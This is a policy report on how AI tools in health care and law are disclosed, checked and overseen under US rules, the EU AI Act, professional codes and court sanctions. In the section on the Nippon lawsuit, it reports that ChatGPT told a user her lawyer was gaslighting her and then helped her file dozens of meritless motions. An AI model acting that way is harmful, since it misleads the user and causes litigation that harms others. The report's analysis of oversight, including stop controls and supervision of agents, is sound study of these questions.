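ONC proposed to abolish both duties in December 2025, less than a year after they took effect. It made the repeal final on 26 October 2026, when it published the HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The source attributes and the risk-management duty for predictive tools end on 28 December 2026, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

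Healthcare Dive (2025) reported that ONC said in the proposal it had "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures had improved patient care, for example by getting untested algorithms removed. In the final rule, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the government's expected savings of $1.55 billion for the whole package, so the cost of the model cards can't be worked out from that figure.

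Most public comments opposed removing the cards. Some made Craige's point that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. Hospital procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees needed a standard set of facts to compare vendors and audit tools already in use. The Regulatory Review argues that without it, each buyer has to devise its own questions for every algorithm.

The critics are right that a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts can use a description of training data, even if a doctor on a night shift can't. ONC's point about evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the rule was so new and a hospital that turns down a badly documented tool has little reason to announce it. Still, the critics show only who could have used the information, not that anyone did, and they do not count how many hospitals used the cards to reject or fix a tool.

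ONC's alternatives leave a gap. The FDA does not review many of the tools that HTI-1 covered, such as software that drafts notes. The nondiscrimination rule is an odd substitute because it requires clinicians and their organisations to look for discriminatory tools and reduce the risk of discrimination, and ONC's leaflet had presented the source attributes as information that would help them do this. They still have that duty, but developers no longer have to give them the information they need to carry it out.

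ONC had also proposed to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after providers objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an article for investors, notes that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. The same providers will now have to bargain for information about AI. Guidance for health care organisations described by Mondaq suggests a voluntary model card from CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, which providers can use as a template, though vendors don't have to complete it.

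### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system, usually the product maker, must tell the deployer. Article 53(1)(b) sets out what the provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe foreseeable risks, the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret its logs. This is close to what the hospital needs, and it covers logs, which a typical model card does not.

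But the Act qualifies some of the most useful items. The provider must describe the system's performance for particular groups of people, and its training and test data, only "when appropriate". The instructions must cover version changes that the provider had planned at its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), but they need not cover an unexpected change in the underlying model. The instructions also go to the deployer, normally the hospital, so the doctor sees them only if the hospital passes them on.

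Article 53(1)(b) requires the model developer to give product makers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and architecture, the size of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list test results or error rates. A company building the hospital's chatbot would learn how to connect the model and roughly what went into it, but would have to measure how often it gets a dose wrong.

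The model developer may also protect its trade secrets, and models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption has some logic because anyone can download and test an open model, but testing costs money, and the small companies that favour free models are often the least able to pay for it.

### What companies disclose in practice

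Public documents tend to omit the facts a buyer most needs. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The study design was missing from 47% of the summaries, the training sample size from 53%, and patient demographics from about 96%. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that a device detects.

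These figures cover only public information. The FDA receives more than it publishes, and a manufacturer may give a serious customer further data in confidence. But a hospital can hardly use the public summaries to compare several products before contacting vendors, and a doctor given a product the hospital has already bought is unlikely to see the confidential data.

European buyers have had similar trouble. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products on sale in Europe. Scores ran from 6% to 61% of the available points, with a median of 29%. The sample is small, though all 14 products had passed the checks needed for sale.

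Developers of general-purpose models may be becoming less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is partly due to a harder test, since the researchers changed some of the questions between the two editions.

### Reading the model card for Whisper

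OpenAI's model card for Whisper, the speech-to-text model behind Nabla's note-taking tool, illustrates the uses and limits of a fairly candid disclosure. The table compares what the card says with the questions a hospital considering Nabla's tool would have had.

| The hospital's question | What the card contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model suitable for medical notes? | A recommendation against high-risk uses, and advice to test the model in its setting before deployment | Any test on medical consultations |
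| What did it learn from? | For the original models, 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, about 65% of it in English | The share of medical speech |
| Does it work equally well for all patients? | A warning that accuracy varies with accent and may vary with gender, race and age | Error rates for each group |
| How does it fail? | A warning that it can produce text nobody spoke, and can repeat itself | How often this happens |
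| Which version is in use? | Release dates for the main versions | The version in Nabla's product, and the effect of Nabla's changes |

A hospital that read this card would know what to ask Nabla, above all how often its version invents text and whether clinicians can replay the audio. It could not work out the answers. Nor could OpenAI have supplied all of them, because Nabla's tuning had produced a different system. (European law might not have helped much here. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gave a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose, so Article 53 would probably not cover Whisper.)

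Outside researchers supplied some of the missing information. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 short recordings and found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language, and 1.2% for the comparison group. The team judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or false associations.

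A hospital can plan around a number like that, and is much less likely to overlook it than the words "may include text nobody spoke." If a ten-minute visit is split into 60 ten-second recordings, and 1% of recordings contain invented text at random, about 45% of visits will have at least one invention. This is only an illustration, because Nabla's version may well have done better and the recordings studied were not medical visits. But a hospital that had seen such an estimate would have had good reason to refuse any tool that erased the audio.

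### When disclosure enables oversight

Developers sometimes treat disclosure as shifting responsibility to the recipient, which is fair when the recipient can act on the information. If a developer states clearly that it tested a program only on adults, and a doctor uses it on a child anyway, the doctor can answer for that choice. But a warning that outputs "may contain errors" gives the doctor nothing to do except check everything, which the doctor may not have the time or records to do.

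OpenAI publicly and specifically advised against high-risk uses of Whisper, but it addressed this advice to developers rather than to the people downstream who were exposed to the errors. OpenAI can point to the warning if someone sues, but the warning did not lead anyone to measure the error rate or keep the recordings. A bill in the US Congress, the RISE Act, would go further by making publication of a model card one of the conditions for a developer's immunity from some lawsuits.

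The usefulness of a disclosure also depends on the recipient's resources. A large hospital can give 31 attributes to a data scientist, who can compare the developer's test population with the hospital's own patients. A two-doctor clinic that receives the same document learns of a risk but can do little about it. The clinic may even be worse off in one respect, since it can no longer claim that it did not know about the risk.

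Records of a system's use can reveal problems that a description of its design cannot. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the figure to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. They therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. No model card could have shown in advance that human review would change so many outcomes. These cases were not necessarily AI errors, because such a system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to people. The public learned of these results only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

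Craige would have kept the source attributes and made them machine-readable, with a record of each version, so that hospital committees could verify them continuously. With the chatbot that had a silent fallback, the hospital's software could then detect that a different model had started answering and alert someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off. A clinic with nobody in that role would still depend on the developer to catch the problem.

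## What the professions require of doctors and lawyers

When developers disclose little, the people who use their systems have to do the checking. Doctors and lawyers had a duty to check their work long before AI. Both need a licence to practise and must follow a code of conduct to keep it. If a patient, client, colleague or judge complains, a licensing body investigates, may hold a hearing, and can reprimand the professional or suspend or revoke the licence. In the United States, state medical boards do this for doctors. For lawyers, a bar authority brings the case and the state's highest court usually makes the final decision. Judges can also punish lawyers directly for what they file in court.

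This system covers much of what the FDA does not regulate. A medical board judges the doctor's conduct, so it need not decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. A doctor who copies a wrong dose from a general-purpose chatbot is as accountable as one who copies it from an out-of-date textbook. But the board deals with one doctor at a time, after the event, and mostly when someone complains, so somebody has to notice the error first. Errors are easier to miss in a clinical note, which goes into a record the patient may never read, than in a lawyer's brief, where the opponent has every reason to look up the citations and the judge can do the same. If the patient gets worse, the family may well blame the illness and not suspect an error.

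### What medical boards expect of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards but cannot bind them, set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Boards regulate physicians, not tools, so the FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. It wants boards to apply more scrutiny the closer a tool's function comes to practising medicine.

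A doctor who consults an AI tool takes on a duty whether or not they follow its advice. The FSMB warns that following the advice without an independent reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the advice should record why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient comes to harm. Once the tool has produced a result, the doctor may not simply ignore it. This is good discipline, but it also gives doctors an incentive to avoid the tool, since they have nothing to explain if they never open it.

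The FSMB also expects doctors to know how developers designed a tool and what data they trained it on. That expectation was optimistic in 2024, and the repeal of the US model-card rule will make it harder to meet. For systems too complex for anyone to follow, the FSMB asks the doctor for a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output. Most doctors could give one, but a plausible interpretation can be wrong, and a board has little way to tell. The demand for a medical reason is more useful, because a board can judge whether halving a dose made sense for the patient without understanding the software.

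AI scribes fit the existing rules best. Doctors must review the records that AI writes for them, and boards discipline doctors for bad records. The FSMB attributes 6% of all disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 to inadequate record-keeping. A board could therefore use existing rules to discipline a doctor who signed a note full of invented text, but it could not act against a vendor that erased the recording the doctor needed to check the note.

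The Federation of State Medical Boards says hospitals and insurers that select AI tools should train physicians, give them reports on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. It also asks developers to build tools that boards can audit. Boards can't enforce these requests because they have no power over hospitals' purchasing or developers' designs. A doctor is still responsible for a prescription even if the hospital provides no reports on the tool's performance.

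By May 2026 the FSMB had decided that boards needed more than its 2024 statement. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. Utah had already announced a pilot of such a tool in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A rule that makes the physician responsible for every use of AI applies to no one when no physician is involved.

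### State laws on review and disclosure

Some states have turned parts of this guidance into law. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence and review every AI-created record to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients they use AI. Violations carry civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000.

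California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The sender can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Illinois went further for mental health care in August 2025, with a law that bars AI from conducting therapy and requires a licensed therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

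California's exemption lets review replace disclosure, although the two protect patients in different ways. A review might catch a wrong instruction before the patient sees it, and a notice gives the patient a reason to ask questions. A doctor with forty messages waiting can skim each one and send it without the notice, so the patient gets neither a careful check nor a warning. Texas requires both review and disclosure, which is safer in theory. Neither state specifies how thorough the review must be or requires anyone to measure how many errors it catches.

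California has also given its health licensing boards limited power over developers. The boards can enforce AB 489, which since January 2026 has barred companies that develop or deploy an AI system from using titles or phrases that falsely imply its advice comes from a licensed health professional. But the law concerns how a product is presented, so it does not prohibit bad advice from a chatbot that is clearly labeled as software.

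### The American Bar Association's Opinion 512

Lawyers have more detailed guidance. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is not itself binding, but courts and state regulators often follow the ABA's reading of its own rules. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* lists six areas of guidance. Competence, confidentiality, candour to the court and supervision matter most for oversight. The other two, communication and fees, cover when to tell clients about AI and how to bill them for it.

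Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. Lawyers need not become experts in AI, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer who wants a tool to summarise many long contracts can first read a smaller set and compare them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every contract in the full set. This is sensible and resembles a small local trial that a hospital might run, though the lawyer would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

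The duty of confidentiality limits what a lawyer may type into an AI tool. Some systems learn from their users' inputs, so one client's confidential information could appear in an answer to someone else. The ABA says that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the case into such a system, and that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to read the tool's terms of use or consult someone who has.

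Almost all the public cases involve the duty of candour to the court. A lawyer must not make false statements of law or fact to a judge and must correct any they do make, whether the error came from a chatbot or a trainee. The ABA tells lawyers to check AI output, including every citation, before they file it.

Partners and managers have a duty to supervise, so even if they don't use AI themselves, they must set a clear policy on it and train their staff to follow it. The ABA also applies its older advice on outsourcing to AI vendors. Lawyers should look into the company's reputation and security, make sure the contract protects client data, and find out whether the vendor will report a breach. A large firm can do this, but a sole practitioner with a monthly subscription can hardly supervise OpenAI, and in practice can only accept the terms or choose another product.

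More than a year after the ABA issued the opinion, many firms had not done even the part within their control, according to 8am's survey.

### From Mata v. Avianca to suspended licences

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Judge P. Kevin Castel, in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real federal judge on its panel. Castel attached its text to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the fake decision as if it were real, with working links to other fake cases, and removed it within a few days.

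American courts disagreed about whether they needed new rules. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the result. It decided against this in 2024 because existing rules already required accurate filings. In February 2026 the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges checked the case summaries on several free websites and did not find the quotations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem "is getting worse—not better". Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include verification that the authorities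 they cite exist.

England's High Court heard two cases together in June 2025, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the second, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that future offenders could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation. She also said that guidance alone was not working, that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners would have to take practical steps, and that the court would ask about those steps in future cases.

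The problem continued after the warning. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. In another, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer produced during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore rely on AI without choosing an AI tool, and a firm's list of approved tools will not prevent this.

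North American penalties for lawyers who misuse AI have moved from fines towards suspension. In June 2026, the US federal appeals court for the western states suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration appeals board then extended the suspension to its own courts, as Mullane (2026) records in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*. A California lawyer with 14 years of practice and no earlier discipline received a one-year suspension for a single filing and must serve 30 days of it, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. An Ontario tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* (Mach, 2026) reported that this may be Canada's first suspension due partly to AI.

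Lying about an error often brings a harsher penalty than the error itself. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the mistake sets a baseline, but delay, concealment and blaming others often decide how severe the consequences become. In an extreme example, a federal judge asked a Cleveland lawyer for copies of four cases she had cited, and she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. She admitted to using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). Her suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for four fake citations alone, because she had also neglected clients badly enough to lose a $625,000 malpractice case.

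Courts have started to look at supervisors as well. Georgia's Supreme Court barred an assistant district attorney from appearing before it for six months over fake citations in a murder case. The court also admonished her boss, the district attorney, according to Mealey's *District Attorney, Assistant Sanctioned For Fake Citations In Georgia Murder Case* (2026). In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over one brief and fined two of them $3,000 each. The judge did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

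Sanctioning a lawyer does not always protect the people who depended on that lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* reports that the trial judge in the Georgia case used the prosecutor's brief to deny the defendant a new trial, and some of the fake citations ended up in the judge's order. Neither the defence nor the judge had caught them in time. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher*, a case in which a lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had demanded an explanation. The court entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case.

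### What the database of court cases measures

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The total can't measure how frequently AI misleads lawyers, although people often cite it that way.

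Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions that Charlotin calls judgment calls. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. It also cannot show what happens in contracts, letters and advice, which make up a great deal of legal work and which a judge may never read.

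The count also has no denominator, because American courts receive many millions of filings a year and nobody knows how many of them AI helped to write. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and he may be right about fake citations in court. But the low number is weaker evidence about legal work that nobody checks.

Coverage varies by country. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases then listed and Canada for 173, and cautions that the list depends on contributions from the public. Charlotin finds American cases more easily because US court information is more accessible. For the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases by late October, counting both suspected and confirmed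 ones.

About 60% of the 1,058 American cases recorded in the database by early June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved attorneys, according to UNC Law Library. A judge can fine people who represent themselves or make them pay the other side's costs. But Opinion 512 does not apply to them, and they have no licence to lose, no duty to train and no employer to write a policy.

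### How often legal research tools are wrong

Lawyers can reduce the risk of citing invented cases by buying a tool built for legal research. These tools search a collection of real documents and then have a language model write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes a wholly fictitious case less likely, but the model can still misread a real case or cite it for something the court never said.

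In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested leading products from Lexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, with more than 200 questions, some of them deliberately tricky. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. If a lawyer asks ten unrelated questions while preparing a brief, and the tool gets each one wrong 17% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 84%. That figure is probably too high, since everyday questions may be easier than the researchers' were, but it shows why lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check its answers.

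A later test was more favourable to AI. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published results for ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. The test did not include Lexis or Westlaw, and neither test covers the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Still, whether a tool that gets a fifth of its answers wrong is usable depends partly on how often lawyers get the same kind of question wrong.

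The kind of error matters as well as the rate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes errors ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Anyone can search for a case name and find that the case does not exist. Someone has to read a real case to find that it says something different, and noticing that a brief left out the client's best argument takes someone who could have written the brief. Elrod observed that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. As tools improve, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that take a lawyer longest to find.

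### Chatbot makers and the unlicensed practice of law

Bar regulators can discipline a lawyer for trusting a tool, but they cannot make the vendor test it, publish its error rate or withdraw it, because the vendor holds no licence. Other agencies can sometimes act, as when the US Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 over its advertising for a "robot lawyer". A more ambitious argument is that a chatbot maker breaks the law by practising without a licence.

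An insurer, Nippon (2026), is suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for practicing law without a license. A woman who had settled a disability claim against Nippon gave ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyer and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, and she fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she used ChatGPT's help to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then brought a new lawsuit. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

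In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). Nippon can answer that an unlicensed person who advised a stranger to reopen a settled case, and drafted the motion, would be in serious trouble. In OpenAI's favour, people have long been free to buy books and software that help them represent themselves, and the woman chose what to file. A chatbot is harder to classify because, like a lawyer and unlike a book, it responds to one person's facts.

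Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the licensing claim focuses on the wrong question, which is whether software can practise law. Nippon also accuses OpenAI of interfering with its settlement contract and abusing the court process. According to the paper, those claims require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. This approach seems stronger because a court would have to examine how OpenAI designed the product rather than what to call it.

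A win on the licensing claim would also do little for lawyers. The claim fits a chatbot that advises the public directly. If a lawyer uses the same chatbot and signs the brief, a licensed person has given the advice, and the vendor can say that it only supplied a tool. The same limit applies to a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. A broad ruling could also hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Charlotin, who has read more of the failures than almost anyone, still thinks AI improves access to justice.

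### Whether strict duties on lawyers have worked

Law is close to a natural experiment in making the professional alone responsible for overseeing AI. The rule was clear from the start, the press covered the punishments widely, and anyone could check a citation. Yet the cases multiplied for more than two years after *Mata*, and by December 2025 Charlotin was finding five or six a day.

The number of cases has since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. He had found only 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, though that figure will grow. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. If he is right, much of the improvement came from the companies that professional rules do not bind, and three years of sanctions reduced the cases less than better software did.

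The fall may have other explanations. More lawyers may be checking their citations because they have read about the suspensions, or judges may be tired of writing about fake cases. Some errors may also have shifted from invented cases to misdescribed ones, which are harder to spot. A useful test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, who don't face professional discipline. A fall among lawyers alone would suggest that discipline works, while a similar fall in both groups would point to the tools. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

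Strict duty still makes it clear who is responsible when a client or judge finds an invented case, and Elrod could fairly write that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. The duty has also created demand for checking. Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, builds free tools that compare AI's work with real court records, and Lexis and Westlaw now label decisions that discuss invented citations. But the duty does not ensure that vendors learn when their products keep making the same mistake. Each judge deals with one brief, and no rule requires anyone to report the error to the vendor or requires the vendor to fix it.

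Medicine imposes the same strict duty but has weaker means of enforcing it. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a doctor often has no such quick check, a point the FDA made to Harrison.ai about radiologists. Fake citations multiplied even in public filings that the opposing side was bound to inspect, so a medical board that waits for complaints is likely to miss many of the errors that doctors sign off on.

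## What hospitals and other deploying organisations must do

Unlike a medical board, which deals with one doctor at a time, a hospital has records of every patient on whom its staff used a tool, so it can find error patterns that no single doctor would notice. It also decides how many AI-drafted notes a doctor must review in an hour, who is told when the software changes, and whether to keep using it.

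### What local testing found in the Epic sepsis tool

The University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis alert and found that it performed well below Epic's own figures. The test also produced numbers that no vendor could have supplied. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) found sepsis in 2,552 hospital stays. The tool raised an alert in only 843 of them, missing two cases in three.

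The team also checked whether the alerts gave clinicians new information. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis, or 7%, had an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. That figure depends on how quickly the hospital's doctors treat sepsis, so a hospital with slower treatment might have gained more from the same software.

A hospital can't just rely on another hospital's result, either. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the tool at nine hospitals in a single network, and its scores ranged from 55%, barely better than chance, to 73%. A good result can also go out of date. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the tool was raising too many spurious alarms. The hospital could do this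 because someone there had the authority to switch them off.

Epic has since revised the tool. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2022 that the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders had allowed the old version to "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current product, but a hospital that follows Epic's advice will have its own version of the model, whose error rate nobody else has measured.

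### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, although the duties do not apply yet. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* sets out the provider's part. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to override it, decide not to use it in a particular case, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The maker of the hospital chatbot might meet these requirements by showing a warning whenever the generic model takes over,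 and by telling the hospital to name a pharmacist who can suspend the dosing advice.

The hospital then has to appoint that pharmacist. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

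Perhaps the most useful part of Article 26 is the requirement that overseers have authority. A junior doctor can usually ignore one bad recommendation, but that doesn't protect patients on the next ward. Someone must have the authority to stop the system for everyone, as Michigan did in 2020.

However, Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it. The nearest duty is to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it applies only as far as the hospital controls those data. Monitoring might well have exposed the weakness of the Epic tool, but only after nurses had started responding to its alerts.

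The article also sets no minimum time for review. "Support" could reasonably include time, but a hospital could still appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority and give that doctor far too many notes to read. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so a hospital whose vendor stores everything on its own servers must negotiate access. The duty to tell people that AI is helping to decide about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A bank that uses AI to score a loan applicant must tell the applicant, but this paragraph of the Act does not require a hospital to tell a patient that software read the scan.

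A hospital can go beyond the minimum by recording and analysing every override and feeding patterns of disagreement back into monitoring, as the law firm DLA Piper advises. This takes few resources and could be very informative, but the numbers are easy to misread. If doctors accept all of 1,000 suggestions, the tool may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital can only tell which by having someone re-examine a sample.

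Management can also undermine a clinician's formal right to decline to use an AI system. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) call for a ban on "forced automation" in medicine as one of five conditions for keeping clinicians in control. Article 14 partly meets this condition because the overseer can decline to use the system. But nothing in Article 26 stops a hospital from setting a daily quota of patients that a doctor can meet only by accepting the AI's output. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept, however, that a doctor needs a reason to refuse a tool where good evidence shows that it reduces errors in the task.

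### AI agents that act many times an hour

Article 14 works best when there is a clear moment for a person to step in. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, often provide no such moment. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, drafting replies and declining requests, dozens of items an hour. The agent saves her little time if she has to approve every action, but if she looks only at the overall pattern, she may not discover a breach of confidence until after the email has gone.

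Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person in charge sets its rules and values and specifies when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. They think this is arguably compatible with Article 14, and they see it as an addition to human intervention, which the stopping conditions would trigger.

If a hospital used an agent to renew prescriptions, it would have to decide in advance which drugs and which patients the agent must pass to a doctor. A pharmacy committee should write these rules, since the doctor on duty can't do it in the middle of a shift. Baum and colleagues' proposal seems right, but they argue for it philosophically and do not test whether committees can foresee the cases that matter.

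### Where doctors and lawyers fall

Article 26 places duties on the deployer of an AI system when the use counts as high-risk. The table shows who the deployer is and whether the use is high-risk in some common cases.

| Use of AI | Deployer | Do the Article 26 duties cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employed doctor uses a high-risk device that analyses scans | The hospital | Yes |
| A doctor in sole practice uses the same device | The doctor | Yes |
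| A lawyer researches a client's case | The firm, or the lawyer in sole practice | No |
| A judge uses AI to draft a judgment | The court | Yes |
| A company filters job applications | The company | Yes, in most cases |
| An employee drafts a reply to a customer | The company | No |

An employed doctor has no direct duty under Article 26. The hospital may assign the doctor to oversee the device, and the doctor then answers to the hospital and the professional regulator. A doctor in sole practice has the same duties as a hospital, because Article 26 has no exception for small practices. That doctor must monitor the device, keep the logs and appoint a competent overseer, who will normally be the same doctor. Nobody else in the practice is likely to notice if the doctor monitors the device poorly.

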